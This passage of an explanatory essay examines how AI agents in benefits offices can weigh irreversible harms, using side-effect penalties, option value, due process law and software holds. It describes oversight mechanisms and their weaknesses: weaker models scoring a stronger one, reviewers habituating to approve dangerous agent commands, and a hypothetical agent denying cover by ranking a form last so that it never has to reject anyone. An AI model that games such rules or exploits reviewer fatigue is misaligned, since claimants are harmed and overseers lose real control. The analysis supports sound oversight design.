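A variant that fits benefits work better rewards the agent for leaving a state in which other people can still begin the things they may want to do, such as paying the rent on the 3rd or collecting a prescription on the 8th. An office could list such activities more easily than it could put a dollar value on a claimant's life. *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) restates the method for agents that pursue complex goals with little supervision, and describes *α*₂ as a budget for how much the agent will give up so that someone else can act.

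Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge several limits. They offer no way to obtain a realistic set of value functions, and if the set is wrong, the agent may harm people while its designers believe it is protecting them. Different people's gains and losses are measured on different scales, and the coefficients only partly correct for this. The agent may also learn never to finish, because the penalty for harming others comes at the end. In practice, other people rarely wait for the agent to finish before they act.

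Even a perfect count of the claimant's options would not show whether stopping the benefit is wrong. Stopping it for someone who now earns $2,000 a month also removes $600 worth of options, but is still the right decision. The agent can use the measure to estimate how much a stop would hurt, but it has to establish entitlement separately.

More recent work takes the same direction. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) defines a person's power as the ability to attain a wide range of possible goals, and gives the agent the aim of increasing it. It assumes the agent has a decent model of how its actions affect people, and benefits offices lack such a model. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) extends the aim to whole populations, combining people's power so that the result is fair across individuals and over time. *An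 Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* replaces the weighing with two steps, in which the agent first rules out actions that would be unacceptable for the person affected and then pursues its own objective among the rest.

### What has carried over to language models

Little of this mathematics has been applied to the agents that offices are starting to use. A language model working through a claim has no list of states and no table of *Q*-values. According to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), researchers have mostly dealt with side effects in such agents by testing for them. One such test, *HarvestBench* (2026), measures whether a model will give something up to avoid running over an animal. Training against side effects is less common. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) describes a coding assistant that learns to fill in only the predictable text and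 leave the design decisions to the user. This preserves the choices of the person giving the instructions, but a benefits agent mostly affects someone else.

The clearest descendant of attainable utility preservation comes from Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*. They keep the shape of the penalty but replace the *Q*-values with any scores at all, such as ratings from smaller language models. If *q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) is the score that overseer *i* gives to action *a*, and *a*₀ is a cautious default action, then the penalty is

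Δ(*s*, *a*) = Σ |*q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*₀)|

and the agent picks the action with the highest *U*(*s*, *a*) − *λ* × Δ(*s*, *a*), where *U* is its own rating. This removes the mismatch over whose options count, because an overseer can rate the claimant's chance of paying the rent as easily as anything else. It keeps the vertical bars, though, so an action that the overseers consider much better than the default costs as much as one they consider much worse.

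Nobody has to guess *λ* either. After each decision, the system records a loss ℓ between 0 and 1 for any harm done and adjusts the weight:

new *λ* = old *λ* + *η* × (ℓ − *α*)

*α* is the rate of harm the designer will tolerate, and *η* is the size of the adjustment. Suppose a housing agent rates closing a claim at 8 and passing it to a caseworker, the default, at 5. Three overseers score the closure 3, 5 and 6, and the default 9, 8 and 8, so the penalty is 6 + 3 + 2 = 11. With *λ* at 0.20, the closure scores 8 − 2.2 = 5.8, and the agent closes the claim. If the closure proves wrongful, ℓ is 1 and, with *α* at 0.05 and *η* at 0.1, *λ* rises to 0.295. Closing an identical claim would then score 4.755, below the default's 5, so the agent would pass it to a caseworker. Each harmless decision then lowers *λ* by 0.005, and after five of them the agent would close such a claim again.

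Overman and Bayati prove that the average loss eventually settles at or below *α*, even if the cases change in the worst possible way, provided that the default action is harmless and the overseers' scores always distinguish other actions from it. They tested the method on text-based adventure games that offer moral choices. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played, and five copies of the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 acted as overseers for matters such as harm and honesty. These are the averages for one game over ten runs of 100 steps:

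| Rule | Avoidable violations | Reward in the game |
|---|---|---|
| Always take the safest action | 0% | 35.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |

The violation rates came close to their targets, and at the loosest target the agent cut violations by about 40 percent with no visible loss of reward. Rewards varied so much between runs that the difference between 55.5 and 54.0 isn't meaningful. But calibration was easy in this game because separate calls to Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted the violations in each available action, which gave the system a loss to learn from after every step.

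A benefits office has no such signal. In the earlier example, if the office counts a loss only when an appeal succeeds, it records a rate of 2.7 percent when the true rate is 20 percent. The recorded rate is below the 5 percent target, so *λ* drifts down and the agent becomes less cautious. Overman and Bayati show that their guarantee survives random errors in the recorded loss as long as they average to zero. Unreported wrongful closures don't, because each one makes the agent look safer than it is.

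Late reports are a smaller problem in theory because a fixed delay only slows the calibration, but in practice it could slow it a great deal. If outcomes arrive up to *D* decisions late, the limit on the average loss after *t* decisions rises by about *D*/*t*. An office that decides 1,000 claims a month and learns of mistakes within six months has a *D* of 6,000. It would need 120,000 decisions, or ten years, to bring that increase down to 5 percentage points. This is a worst-case limit and a real office would probably do better, but it is a weak guarantee for a claimant whose rent is due in two weeks. The random sample of closures described earlier would give a more reliable signal if a caseworker investigated it within days and the office adjusted *λ* only on those results.

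## When to act, wait or ask

An office that doubts a data match can give notice and keep paying benefits for a month, and it may know more by then. In the 1970s, economists studying decisions about land worked out what this kind of delay is worth.

### The value of keeping a choice open

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered a virgin redwood forest that the authorities could either preserve or open to logging. Clear-cutting is practically permanent, while the authorities can still log a standing forest next year. If they will know more about the forest's value by then, they should count losing the chance to use that knowledge as a cost of logging now. Claude Henry published much the same argument that year.

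Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, states the result for two periods. Let θ stand for whatever nobody knows yet, *B*(0, θ) for the later benefit if the forest is standing, and *B*(1, θ) for the later benefit if it is gone. The option value is

E[max{*B*(0, θ), *B*(1, θ)}] − max{E[*B*(0, θ)], E[*B*(1, θ)]}

where E is the average over everything θ might turn out to be. The first term is what the authorities can expect if they learn θ before choosing, and the second is what they can expect if they have to choose on averages alone. The difference is never negative, because someone who learns θ can always ignore it.

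The option value is zero if waiting brings no information about θ, or if the same choice would be best whatever the authorities learned. OECD's *Quasi-option value* concludes that delay gains nothing when no further information can resolve the uncertainty. If the authorities could undo the logging at no cost, they would lose nothing by acting first and learning later. Waiting is justified only if the option value exceeds the losses from delay.

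The argument that uncertainty favours holding back is well supported for all-or-nothing choices, such as closing a claim. It doesn't always hold when someone can choose how much to commit.

### A month's notice in numbers

The figures in this example are invented and differ from those used earlier. A claimant receives €800 a month in housing benefit, and there is a 10 percent chance that the data match against the claim is wrong. If the office pays for one more month and the match was right, it never recovers 30 percent of the overpayment, or €240. If it stops the payment and the match was wrong, the claimant has a one in five chance of losing their home. The office values that loss at €15,000, so a wrongful stop costs €3,000 on average.

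Let *p* be the chance that the match is wrong, *k* the €240, *L* the €3,000, and *r* the share of errors that a month's notice brings to light. The expected costs are:

stop at once: *p* × *L*

give notice and keep paying: (1 − *p*) × *k* + *p* × (1 − *r*) × *L*

Stopping payments at once costs 0.10 × €3,000 = €300. If the office gives notice and every wrongly matched claimant answers, it loses only the unrecovered overpayments, 0.90 × €240 = €216. If only half of them answer, the office wrongly stops payments to the other half a month later, which adds €150 and brings the total to €366. Giving notice costs less than stopping at once when *p* is above *k*/(*k* + *rL*).

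| Errors that the notice brings to light | Option value | Expected cost of notice | Cheaper choice at 10% | Error rate above which notice is cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | €300 | €216 | Notice | 7.4% |
| Half | €150 | €366 | Stop at once | 13.8% |
| None | €0 | €516 | Stop at once | Never |

The option values assume that an office would stop the payment at the end of the month if it learned nothing, because paying indefinitely would cost more. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, distinguishes two quantities called "option value". One is the value of learning while the option stays open, which is €300 in the first row. The other is the net value of keeping it open, which is €84 after subtracting the month's cost of €216.

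Waiting is therefore worthwhile only if the notice reveals enough of the errors. At a 10 percent error rate, it has to reveal at least 72 percent of them. A 14-page form like the one HMRC sent to some parents may well reveal fewer, and a letter sent to an old address reveals none. An office could gain more by adding a phone call to the letter than by refining its estimate of *p*.

The result is just as sensitive to the harm estimate. If one in ten wrongly stopped claimants lost their home instead of one in five, stopping at once would cost €150, less than even a perfect notice. Similarly, the OECD chapter describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which the option value mattered much less to the decision than getting the ordinary values of the forest right.

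### What it costs to ask

The agent could also ask a caseworker. *Value of Information*, a 2026 paper on communication between agents and people, uses 1960s decision theory to derive the usual rule that an agent should ask only if the expected improvement in the decision outweighs the burden of asking. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) adds that a question has no positive value as information if the answer would not change the agent's beliefs, its permissions or the value of any action. In Robodebt, the staff checks that relied on the same averaged income gave permission to proceed without adding any information.

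Suppose a review costs €40 in staff time. The table uses the same 10 percent error rate.

| What the caseworker does | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Rings the claimant the same day and finds half the errors | €40 + €150 = €190 |
| Approves nearly everything the same day and catches 5% of the errors | €40 + €285 = €325 |
| Finds half the errors, but only after another payment has gone out | €40 + €216 + €150 = €406 |

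A good check is better than even a perfect notice if it happens the same day, but worse than stopping at once if it comes after a long queue. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that handing over a decision recovers the most before an irreversible step and may recover less as side effects accumulate.

The queue for a person's answers depends on what all the agents are asking. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models several agents that share one person, who is available only some of the time. Each agent can search the records for a missing fact, do other work, or ask. The model applies separate penalties for the interruption, the time taken to answer and each period of delay.

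Each failed search makes the next one less likely to succeed. Suppose there is an even chance that the claimant's payslip is somewhere in the office's files, and that one search finds it 60 percent of the time if it is there. The first search has a 30 percent chance of success. If it fails, the second has a 17 percent chance, and if that fails too, the third has an 8 percent chance, so the agent should soon give up and ask. Asking early may be better if the agent has other work while it waits, and it can withdraw the question if the payslip turns up. Wang and colleagues also show that no ranking that scores each question on its own is always optimal, because the right order depends on what else is in the queue. Their method, which estimates how much the tasks in each pair delay each other, cost 18 to 31 percent less on average than three standard rules for when to ask. But their model assumes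 that the person always answers correctly.

Software development offers the best evidence on how far real reviewers depart from that. Users of Claude Code, a programming agent, approve 97 percent of its requests for permission, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of those requests are probably harmless, so Anthropic also ran an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one request replaced by an obviously dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent refused it. The share fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89 percent of the same commands. Anthropic was arguing for that check, and people may be more careful with their own projects than in a test environment, but neither point readily explains the decline within a session.

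In the housing example, a €40 review saves €51 if the reviewer catches 17 percent of errors. If the reviewer catches only 5 percent, the review saves €15, which is less than it costs.

In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) found a slower drift toward approval among 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code from AI agents. The approval rate rose from 30.1 percent in the first half of their reviews to 36.8 percent in the second. Comments per review fell by 22 percent between their earliest and latest reviews, though the reviewers took longer to respond. Approval of code written by people fell over the same months. The agents' code may have improved, which would justify some of the extra approvals, but the researchers did not measure its quality directly.

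Benefits caseworkers may have further reasons to agree with a tool's recommendations. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026), a participant from a civil-society organisation noted that caseworkers using a tool called Avola might be short of time and have to justify in writing any departure from its recommendation. Agreeing takes one click, so an office could make the effort more equal by asking for a sentence of reasons either way. It could also plant known errors among the cases to see who catches them, as *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests.

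Human review can still be worthwhile. *Better Together?* (2025) reports a field experiment in child protection in which human oversight of an algorithm improved both efficiency and equity, and suggests that people may have information the algorithm lacks. Caseworkers can use what they know only if they have time, so it makes sense to send them fewer cases. Anthropic's users rejected 39 percent of the plans Claude presented but only 3 percent of single requests, which suggests that people examine a few large questions more carefully than many small ones.

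### What waiting does to people

Failing to act also harms people. In the UK, Carer's Allowance pays £83.30 a week to people who look after a disabled person for at least 35 hours. Anyone who earns even a penny over the weekly limit loses the whole payment for that week. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) receives alerts from the tax authority when a carer's earnings look too high, but for years it left many of them unopened. Because it lacked staff, the DWP investigated an average of 380 cases a month out of 3,220 that merited investigation between 2016 and 2018, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into overpayments of Carer's Allowance*. Sayce (2025) found in *Independent Review of Carer's Allowance Overpayments* that the DWP examined about half of the alerts from 2019 to 2024.

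The carers kept receiving money they would have to pay back. A year of overpayments to one carer came to about £4,000 in 2023–24, and in that year the DWP identified 339 new overpayments of more than £10,000. Carers told Sayce about shame, illness and debts they hid from close family. An agent that always put off stopping payments because stops are hard to undo would create more of these debts.

Stopping the allowance at every alert would have been worse. Of the 50,000 alerts that the DWP investigated in 2022–23, only 25 percent led it to detect or prevent an overpayment, according to the National Audit Office's *Carer's Allowance* (2024). The DWP's mistake was to wait without telling anyone. An unopened alert belongs in the bottom row of the notice table, where delay brings no information, though here the delay lasts months or years. A prompt letter would have let carers cut their hours,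 report a mistake or at least put the money aside.

The housing example also leaves out part of this harm. When the match is right, the office recovers €560 of the extra month's payment from a claimant who may already have spent it. If repayment causes each of these claimants more than about €93 worth of harm, stopping at once becomes the better choice even when the notice works perfectly. The office could waive the debt, but it would then lose the full €800 in nine cases out of ten, or €720 on average, and notice would be the better choice only at error rates above 21 percent. The same 21 percent threshold applies to deliberate fraud if the office never recovers any of the money. Someone who expects the extra month's payment may also plan to collect it.

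Each hour a caseworker spends on a doubtful closure also keeps someone further down the queue waiting for a first claim to be paid.

### Irreversible losses on both sides

A penalty on irreversible change favours the status quo unless something offsets it. For example, when a new applicant is entitled to housing benefit, refusing the claim leaves the payment record unchanged, while approving it sends out money that the office may never recover. The penalty therefore favours refusal, even though the applicant can lose a home just as easily as a claimant whose payments have stopped.

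*Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (Sunstein, 2008) makes the general objection that irreversibility alone does not call for special precautions. Every loss is irreversible in the sense that nobody gets the time back, and even the loss of a wisdom tooth is permanent. Serious irreversible losses may also follow whether or not precautions are taken. Cutting emissions avoids lasting damage to the climate but puts money into equipment that nobody can turn back into cash. The burden of caution may also fall on the people least able to bear it, as with the claimants who owe €560.

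This is a good argument against ruling out every irreversible action. It is much weaker against the calculation above, which counts the losses from both waiting and stopping and can favor either. US courts weigh similar quantities when they decide what hearing a claimant is owed before benefits are stopped.

Sunstein adds that flexibility is sometimes worth giving up, and cites Ulysses, who had himself tied to the mast. An office under pressure to reduce overpayments might likewise commit in advance to giving notice whenever the error rate is above a set level. Otherwise it could talk itself into a lower estimate of *p* when money is short.

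### Losses that money cannot stand for

Another objection is that a lost home is not equivalent to €15,000 or any other sum. No payment would put a family back where it was after losing its home, or after a child goes into care, as some did in the Netherlands. Sunstein takes this seriously as a second meaning of "irreversible", in which what is lost is unlike anything that could replace it. But he also points out that people constantly make trade-offs involving such things. Parents take some precautions for their children and not others, without thinking that a child has a price.

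An office makes such a trade-off whether or not it writes the figure down. Immediately stopping 1,000 claims like the one in the example leads to 100 wrongful stops and 20 lost homes. A notice that works perfectly prevents all 20 losses and costs €216,000, or €10,800 per home. If it finds only half the errors, it prevents ten, at €21,600 per home. The recommendation changed earlier because €15,000 lies between those two figures.

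An official who dislikes the €15,000 can drop it and look at the homes and the money side by side. This is more honest than a single total, and an AI agent could easily present the choice that way, but the official would still have to choose. For the worst losses, the office could set a rule instead of a price, for example that nobody stops a payment to a household with children until a caseworker has spoken to a parent. The rule would also cost money and take caseworkers' time, but the agent wouldn't have to put a value on a child's home in each file.

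### One mistake in 100,000 files

Errors in different claims can share a cause, as with the employer that reported two months' wages as one. Suppose first that an agent handles 100,000 claims and that each match has its own 10 percent chance of being wrong. Stopping all the payments would produce about 10,000 wrongful stops and 2,000 lost homes. Now suppose instead that there is a 10 percent chance that a single faulty rule has made all 100,000 matches wrong. Stopping all the payments would then have a 10 percent chance of making 20,000 households lose their homes, and would otherwise harm nobody. The expected cost is €30 million in both cases, or €300 per claim, so an agent that assesses claims one at a time cannot tell the two cases apart.

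The office can learn far more from a short delay when errors share a cause than when they are independent. Suppose caseworkers investigate 100 randomly chosen files before anyone loses a payment, at a total cost of €4,000. If the errors are independent, they find about ten, which saves €30,000 but does nothing directly for the other 99,900 files. If the errors share one cause, the first few phone calls reveal it, and the office avoids almost the entire €30 million expected loss. A short delay is therefore worth most for correlated errors, which also do the most damage.

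Real faults usually lie in between. A rule that misreads back pay affects only people who received it, and the UK's travel data was far worse for Northern Ireland than elsewhere. The office should therefore draw its first batch at random from all the files, because a batch from one region could miss the fault. It should also return to a small batch after any change to the agent's instructions or model. HMRC, for example, had never piloted the procedure it rolled out for child benefit.

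A halt rule can be simple. Suppose the office stops payments in batches of 500 and investigates a random 50 from each batch before starting the next. At the usual error rate of 10 percent, it will find about five mistakes in each sample. If it halts when it finds ten or more, it will halt needlessly after about one batch in 40, but it will catch a rise to 30 percent about 96 percent of the time. A rise in successful appeals is also a useful signal, but it comes later and misses people who never appeal.

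Processing 100,000 files at one batch a week would take almost four years. Doubling the batch after each clean result would cut this to eight weeks, but the last batch would contain 36,500 files, and a fault that first appeared in that batch would affect all of them. Claude Code has a halt rule on a much smaller scale. It goes back to asking the user when its automated check blocks three actions in a row or twenty in one session.

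Sampling fails, however, if the reviewers apply the same faulty rule. Sayce found that the DWP's 2020 guidance on averaging carers' earnings was inconsistent with the regulations. A reviewer who checked a carer's debt against the guidance would have found nothing wrong, however small the batch, because finding the error required comparing the guidance with the law.

The DWP didn't stop promptly even after Sayce reported the fault in July 2025. In January 2026 it sent out 1,400 repayment demands based on the averaging rules, according to Benefits and Work's *DWP continues to persecute carers even as it begins overpayments review*. It is now reassessing overpayments going back to April 2015 (UK government, *Review of Carer's Allowance Overpayments*). The department estimates that it may reduce, cancel or refund the debts of about 25,000 carers, according to the Centre for Care's *Accountability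 and action at last for unpaid carers with Carer's Allowance overpayments* (2026). In October a minister told a member of parliament that carers awaiting reassessment need not do anything, because the department would contact them if it needed more information (UK Parliament, *Carer's Allowance*, 2026).

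## Notice, continued payment and appeal

Someone who disputes a decision to stop their payments may wait months for an outcome. By then, the office's ability to undo any harm depends largely on whether it kept paying during the dispute. Many legal systems therefore regulate when a stop takes effect, as well as who decides on it. Two US rulings from the 1970s set out most of the arguments about this timing.

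### Goldberg v. Kelly

In the late 1960s, twenty people in New York City sued over welfare payments that officials had ended or were about to end. At the time, officials could end payments without first giving notice or a hearing. One of the twenty, Juan DeJesus, had lost his payments for refusing drug counselling, though he said he did not use drugs. His payments resumed the day after he filed his complaint.

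After the suits began, the city adopted a fairly careful procedure. A caseworker who doubted that a recipient was still eligible first had to discuss it with them. If a supervisor agreed that the aid should end, the recipient got a letter with the reasons and had seven days to ask a higher official to review the file. If that official also agreed, the payments stopped immediately. The recipient could then have a full hearing, and received all the withheld money if they won. The rules allowed 22 working days for the hearing and the decision, but officials did not meet that deadline.

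The plaintiffs argued that this was still inadequate, partly because they could not appear in person before the official who reviewed the file.

In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), a majority of the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure, required a hearing before welfare payments ended. A later hearing was not enough, because wrongly stopping the payments could take away "the very means by which to live while he waits". Someone who has to find money for food is also less able to fight the decision. According to a footnote, losing welfare could also mean losing state medical cover, which is in effect the copying route.

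The hearing could be informal, but the recipient had to be able to speak to an impartial decision-maker, question adverse witnesses and bring a lawyer. The majority considered written statements unrealistic for most recipients, who lacked the education to write effectively. A state could skip the early hearing if it kept paying until the full hearing.

The majority accepted that people who turned out to be ineligible would probably never repay the money. Justice Black, dissenting, predicted that governments would respond by investigating new applicants exhaustively, so some would never get benefits and others would be destitute while they waited. He offered no evidence, but the concern is reasonable, because an office that finds it hard to stop payments has reason to be slower to start them. The majority responded by calling for the hearings to be held quickly.

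### Mathews v. Eldridge

George Eldridge had received disability insurance since 1968. In 1972 a state agency sent him a questionnaire, obtained reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant, and wrote to him that his disability seemed to have ended. The letter gave reasons and offered him time to send more evidence. He replied that the agency already had enough, and his payments stopped after July.

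In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Court ruled by six votes to two that the agency could stop the payments first and hold the hearing later. The majority opinion, available as the Social Security Administration's *SSR 76-23c* (1976), weighs three factors:

- the private interest, which is what the person stands to lose
- the risk of a wrongful loss under the existing procedure, and how much a further safeguard would reduce it
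- the government's interest, including the cost of that safeguard

They roughly correspond to the quantities in the break-even calculation for a month's notice, though the Court did not put numbers on them. The majority saw several differences from *Goldberg*.

| | Welfare | Disability insurance |
|---|---|---|
| Financial need | A condition of getting the benefit | Not a condition, so recipients might have savings or other income |
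| Evidence | Often depended on whether someone was telling the truth | Mostly written reports by doctors |
| Chance to answer | A written statement, which many could not write well | A detailed questionnaire, access to the file, and doctors who could put the case in writing |
| Ruling | Hearing first | Stop first, hearing later |

The majority also expected most people to appeal if payments continued until the hearing, and warned that the cost might come "out of the pockets of the deserving". It acknowledged that a recipient could wait more than a year for a hearing decision, and noted in a footnote that the median savings of disabled workers' families were $940.

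The two sides disagreed about how often the agency was wrong. Eldridge's supporters cited a reversal rate of 58.6 percent among people who appealed beyond the first review, while the government calculated an overall rate of 3.3 percent by excluding reversals at that review. The majority gave these figures limited weight because people could submit new evidence at every stage, so a reversal did not prove that the original decision had been careless. But someone who was disabled all along still went a year without benefits, even if the reversal was based on new evidence.

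Justice Brennan, dissenting, called the Supreme Court majority's view of the loss speculative. He cited evidence that after the payments stopped, creditors foreclosed on the Eldridge home and repossessed the furniture, and the couple and their children had to sleep in one bed.

The majority in Mathews v. Eldridge (1976) answered that procedure should suit "the generality of cases, not the rare exceptions". That was a strong argument at the time, because identifying the recipients with no other means of support would have taken a lot of staff time. It is weaker for an office whose AI agent can check each file for other income before it proposes stopping payments.

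The majority also treated back pay in two ways. When it let Eldridge sue before he had finished the agency's appeals, it accepted as plausible that back pay would not repair the damage from wrongly stopping his benefits. But when it judged the procedure, it reasoned that full back pay left him with only an interest in uninterrupted income, and it gave that interest less weight than the Court had in *Goldberg*.

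Mashaw's *The Supreme Court's Due Process Calculus for Administrative Adjudication* argues that the test concentrates on technique and neglects the values that due process serves. For example, a person might be owed an explanation and a chance to reply even if neither would change the result. Parkin's *Adaptable Due Process* accepts the test's three factors but argues that the facts have changed. Because of work requirements, more recipients would have to miss work to attend a hearing. Automated cut-offs are hard to challenge, and cuts to legal aid have left few people with a lawyer.

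Congress has since gone further than the Court required. Under a law first passed in 1983, a person the agency finds no longer disabled can keep receiving payments until the hearing decision if they ask within ten days of getting the notice. They may have to repay the money if they lose.

### What each protection delays

In the earlier housing-benefit example, a mistaken data match arrives on 20 March. The health department copies the list of open claims on 31 March. The $600 is due on 1 April, the rent on 3 April and a prescription on 8 April.

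**Advance notice** delays the record change itself, but it helps only if the notice period is long enough. US federal rules for Medicaid and food assistance generally require at least ten days. Here, ten days would move the closure to 30 March, still before the health department makes its copy, so a claimant who did not reply in time would lose as much as with no notice. Thirty days would move it to 19 April and protect both the April payment and the prescription. The office should therefore count from the payment date rather than use a fixed number of days.

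Mailed notice does not help someone who has moved or never opens the letter. New York's old procedure handled this better than many later ones because a caseworker had to talk to the recipient before anyone wrote the letter. The majority in *Goldberg* thought that combining a conversation with a letter was probably the most effective way to reach people.

**Stated reasons** don't delay the closure on their own, but they can prevent it by telling the claimant what to correct. A claimant can do little with "Your income is too high," but if the letter gives the $2,000, the month and the employer, the claimant can reply that half of the money was back pay. *Automated Administrative Restrictive Decisions*, De Bellis's comparison of eleven legal systems, reports that Dutch courts require authorities to disclose fully and promptly the data and assumptions behind an automated decision. An AI agent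 can write a convincing reason for almost any decision, so the letter should include the records the agent retrieved.

Continued payment during an appeal prevents a missed payment, along with the rent shortfall and any eviction case that could result. The claimant usually has to ask for it before the notice period ends. If that period is ten days and the letter takes three to arrive, the claimant has a week to ask. Someone who appeals on day 12 may still win, but will have gone without the money in the meantime.

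**Recovering the payments if the appeal fails** makes continued payment affordable for the office but risky for the claimant. A three-month appeal at $600 a month could leave a debt of $1,800, which would take three years to repay at $50 a month. Some people with good cases will turn the payments down for fear of that debt. If the office later deducts the debt from other benefits, it can start the same cascade again, as the Dutch tax office did. The *Mathews* opinion describes a partial safeguard. The agency could not recover an overpayment from someone who was not at fault if doing so would defeat the law's purpose or be unfair.

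**Suspensive effect** means that filing an appeal stops a decision from taking effect until the appeal is over. This protects claimants better than an option to request continued payment, because one letter both appeals the decision and keeps the payments going. In Germany it is the general rule for objections to administrative decisions, which people usually have a month to file. But the law on basic income support for jobseekers exempts decisions that withdraw or reduce that support, so the people with the least to live on don't get this protection automatically and have to ask a court to restore it.

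Under Dutch law, by contrast, an objection does not suspend a decision unless a statute provides for it, so a claimant who wants it suspended has to ask a judge for an interim order. France generally follows the same rule, but an appeal against a demand to repay its minimum-income benefit suspends recovery. The Robodebt Royal Commission recommended something similar for disputed debts.

### Rules for automated decisions

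Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects, such as ending a benefit. A national law can authorise these decisions if it includes suitable safeguards, and Germany's social code does so where nothing in the case calls for an official. In 2023 the EU's top court ruled that a credit score can count as an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. By the same reasoning, Article 22 might still apply if a clerk approves whatever an AI agent recommends.

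The EU's AI Act adds duties, including testing, record-keeping and human oversight, for systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. The duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the timetable, and the European Commission's official timeline now gives 2 December 2027. Systems for public authorities that are already in use have a separate deadline, which the original Act set for August 2030. Until the duties apply, a European benefits office with an AI agent mostly has to follow the GDPR and its own administrative law.

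De Bellis reads the AI Act as making fully automated decisions unlawful. That seems too broad, because the Act requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively, which does not mean a person must make every decision.

The UK has loosened its version of Article 22. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows most significant automated decisions, with tighter limits on those that use sensitive data such as health records. The organisation has to tell people about the decision and let them respond, contest it and get a human to intervene. Australian social security law has long let a computer program make decisions that count as the department head's. The Robodebt Royal Commission recommended a common legal framework for such decisions, and the government began consulting on one in November 2024.

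In the United States, the White House budget office's memorandum M-25-21 requires federal agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it, monitor it, and offer affected people a timely human review. Agencies had classed 445 of the 3,611 federal uses of AI in an official inventory as high-impact, according to Caputo's *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026). The memorandum does not directly bind the states, which run Medicaid and food assistance. Six state agencies have committed to using AI tools for the new Medicaid work requirements, and 21 more are considering it, according to Stanford Health Policy's *AI Could Ease Looming Medicaid Work-Requirement Rollout* (2026).

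Nearly all of these rules concern who or what makes the decision and how well, and they do little to control when payments stop. Article 22 gives a claimant who successfully demands a human review no right to the April payment while waiting for that review. The older law on notice and appeals is therefore more useful for keeping a stop reversible, even though it was not written with AI in mind.

### Building the delay into software

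An office could build the same protections into the tools it gives an agent. Parts of this already exist.

| Design | In the housing claim | What exists | What is mostly still a proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A termination entered as a dated proposal | The agent proposes 20 April, and the claim stays open | Legal notice periods | Software that postpones the date if the letter comes back |
| A hold that expires in the person's favour | The hold lapses on 30 March unless an official renews it | A similar rule for suspicious bank payments in the UK | The same default for benefits |
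| Deletion deferred until the appeal period ends | The claimant's documents stay on file | Fixed recovery periods, often 30 days | A deletion date that moves when someone appeals |
| Notice to everyone who received the original change | The health department learns that the closure was wrong | A duty under the GDPR | Automatic delivery to every recipient |

Under the dated proposal, the agent would have no "close claim" tool. It could only propose a date, and separate software would close the claim on that date if the notice had gone out, the time to reply had passed and no appeal was open. That software must also enforce the minimum period, because the agent could otherwise propose the next day. Similarly, for contracts made since 28 April 2026, UK banks generally have to give customers 90 days' notice and an explanation before closing an account, with exceptions such as suspected serious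 crime.

An expiring hold ends unless the office acts, so inaction favours the claimant. HMRC did the opposite when it treated child benefit claimants who did not reply as having left the country. UK money-laundering law already uses expiring holds. A bank that reports a suspicious payment and asks for consent can go ahead if the authorities have not refused within seven working days, and a refusal lapses after 31 days unless a court extends it. In a benefits office, a backlog would then lead to overpayments instead of missed rent, which would give managers a reason to hire more caseworkers. Renewal is the weak point, because an expiry date gives claimants little protection if an official can renew 200 holds with one click.

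Deferred deletion matters most for online accounts and for evidence. Microsoft's directory service keeps a deleted user account for 30 days. But a fixed period can end before the time to appeal does. In the Netherlands, for example, people usually have six weeks to object to an official decision. The GDPR lets people ask an organisation to keep data they need for a legal claim, but they have to ask before it deletes the data.

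Notifying recipients helps correct copies of the wrong data. Article 19 of the GDPR requires an organisation that corrects someone's data to tell everyone it disclosed the data to, unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. An office that never logged who copied its list can easily claim this exception. The correction also has to include the right dates. If the health department learns only that the claim is "active", it may restore the cheap prescriptions from that day and leave the claimant with the bill for April.

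### Human review or tests of the whole system

De Bellis finds a general trend towards more human oversight. Italy's highest administrative court, for instance, requires that a person be able to check, confirm or reject an automated decision. China forbids unfavourable decisions based on technology alone.

A stricter version lets the software approve or refer cases but never reject them. The Stanford researchers suggest that AI could approve straightforward Medicaid cases and pass uncertain ones to staff. *AllotNet* (Nowak, 2026) proposes a similar rule for humanitarian aid, in which the software may put households in a queue for review but "may not reject anyone on its own". Nowak has trained the model only on simulated people. Under this rule, a household at the bottom of the queue still gets nothing if the budget runs out first. An agent in a benefits office could likewise end someone's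 cover without rejecting anything, by putting their renewal form last in the queue.

Caputo favors testing the whole system over reviewing individual decisions. He argues that accumulated procedural safeguards have made government slow and hard to understand, and that case-by-case review cannot keep up with the number of decisions. He proposes that agencies keep a file on each AI system's purpose, tests and versions, and that a large enough change to the model trigger a new legal process. Courts would then defer to agencies that had audited their systems properly. One audit can cover many thousands of decisions, so oversight costs would grow more slowly than the caseload. US courts have not adopted these proposals.

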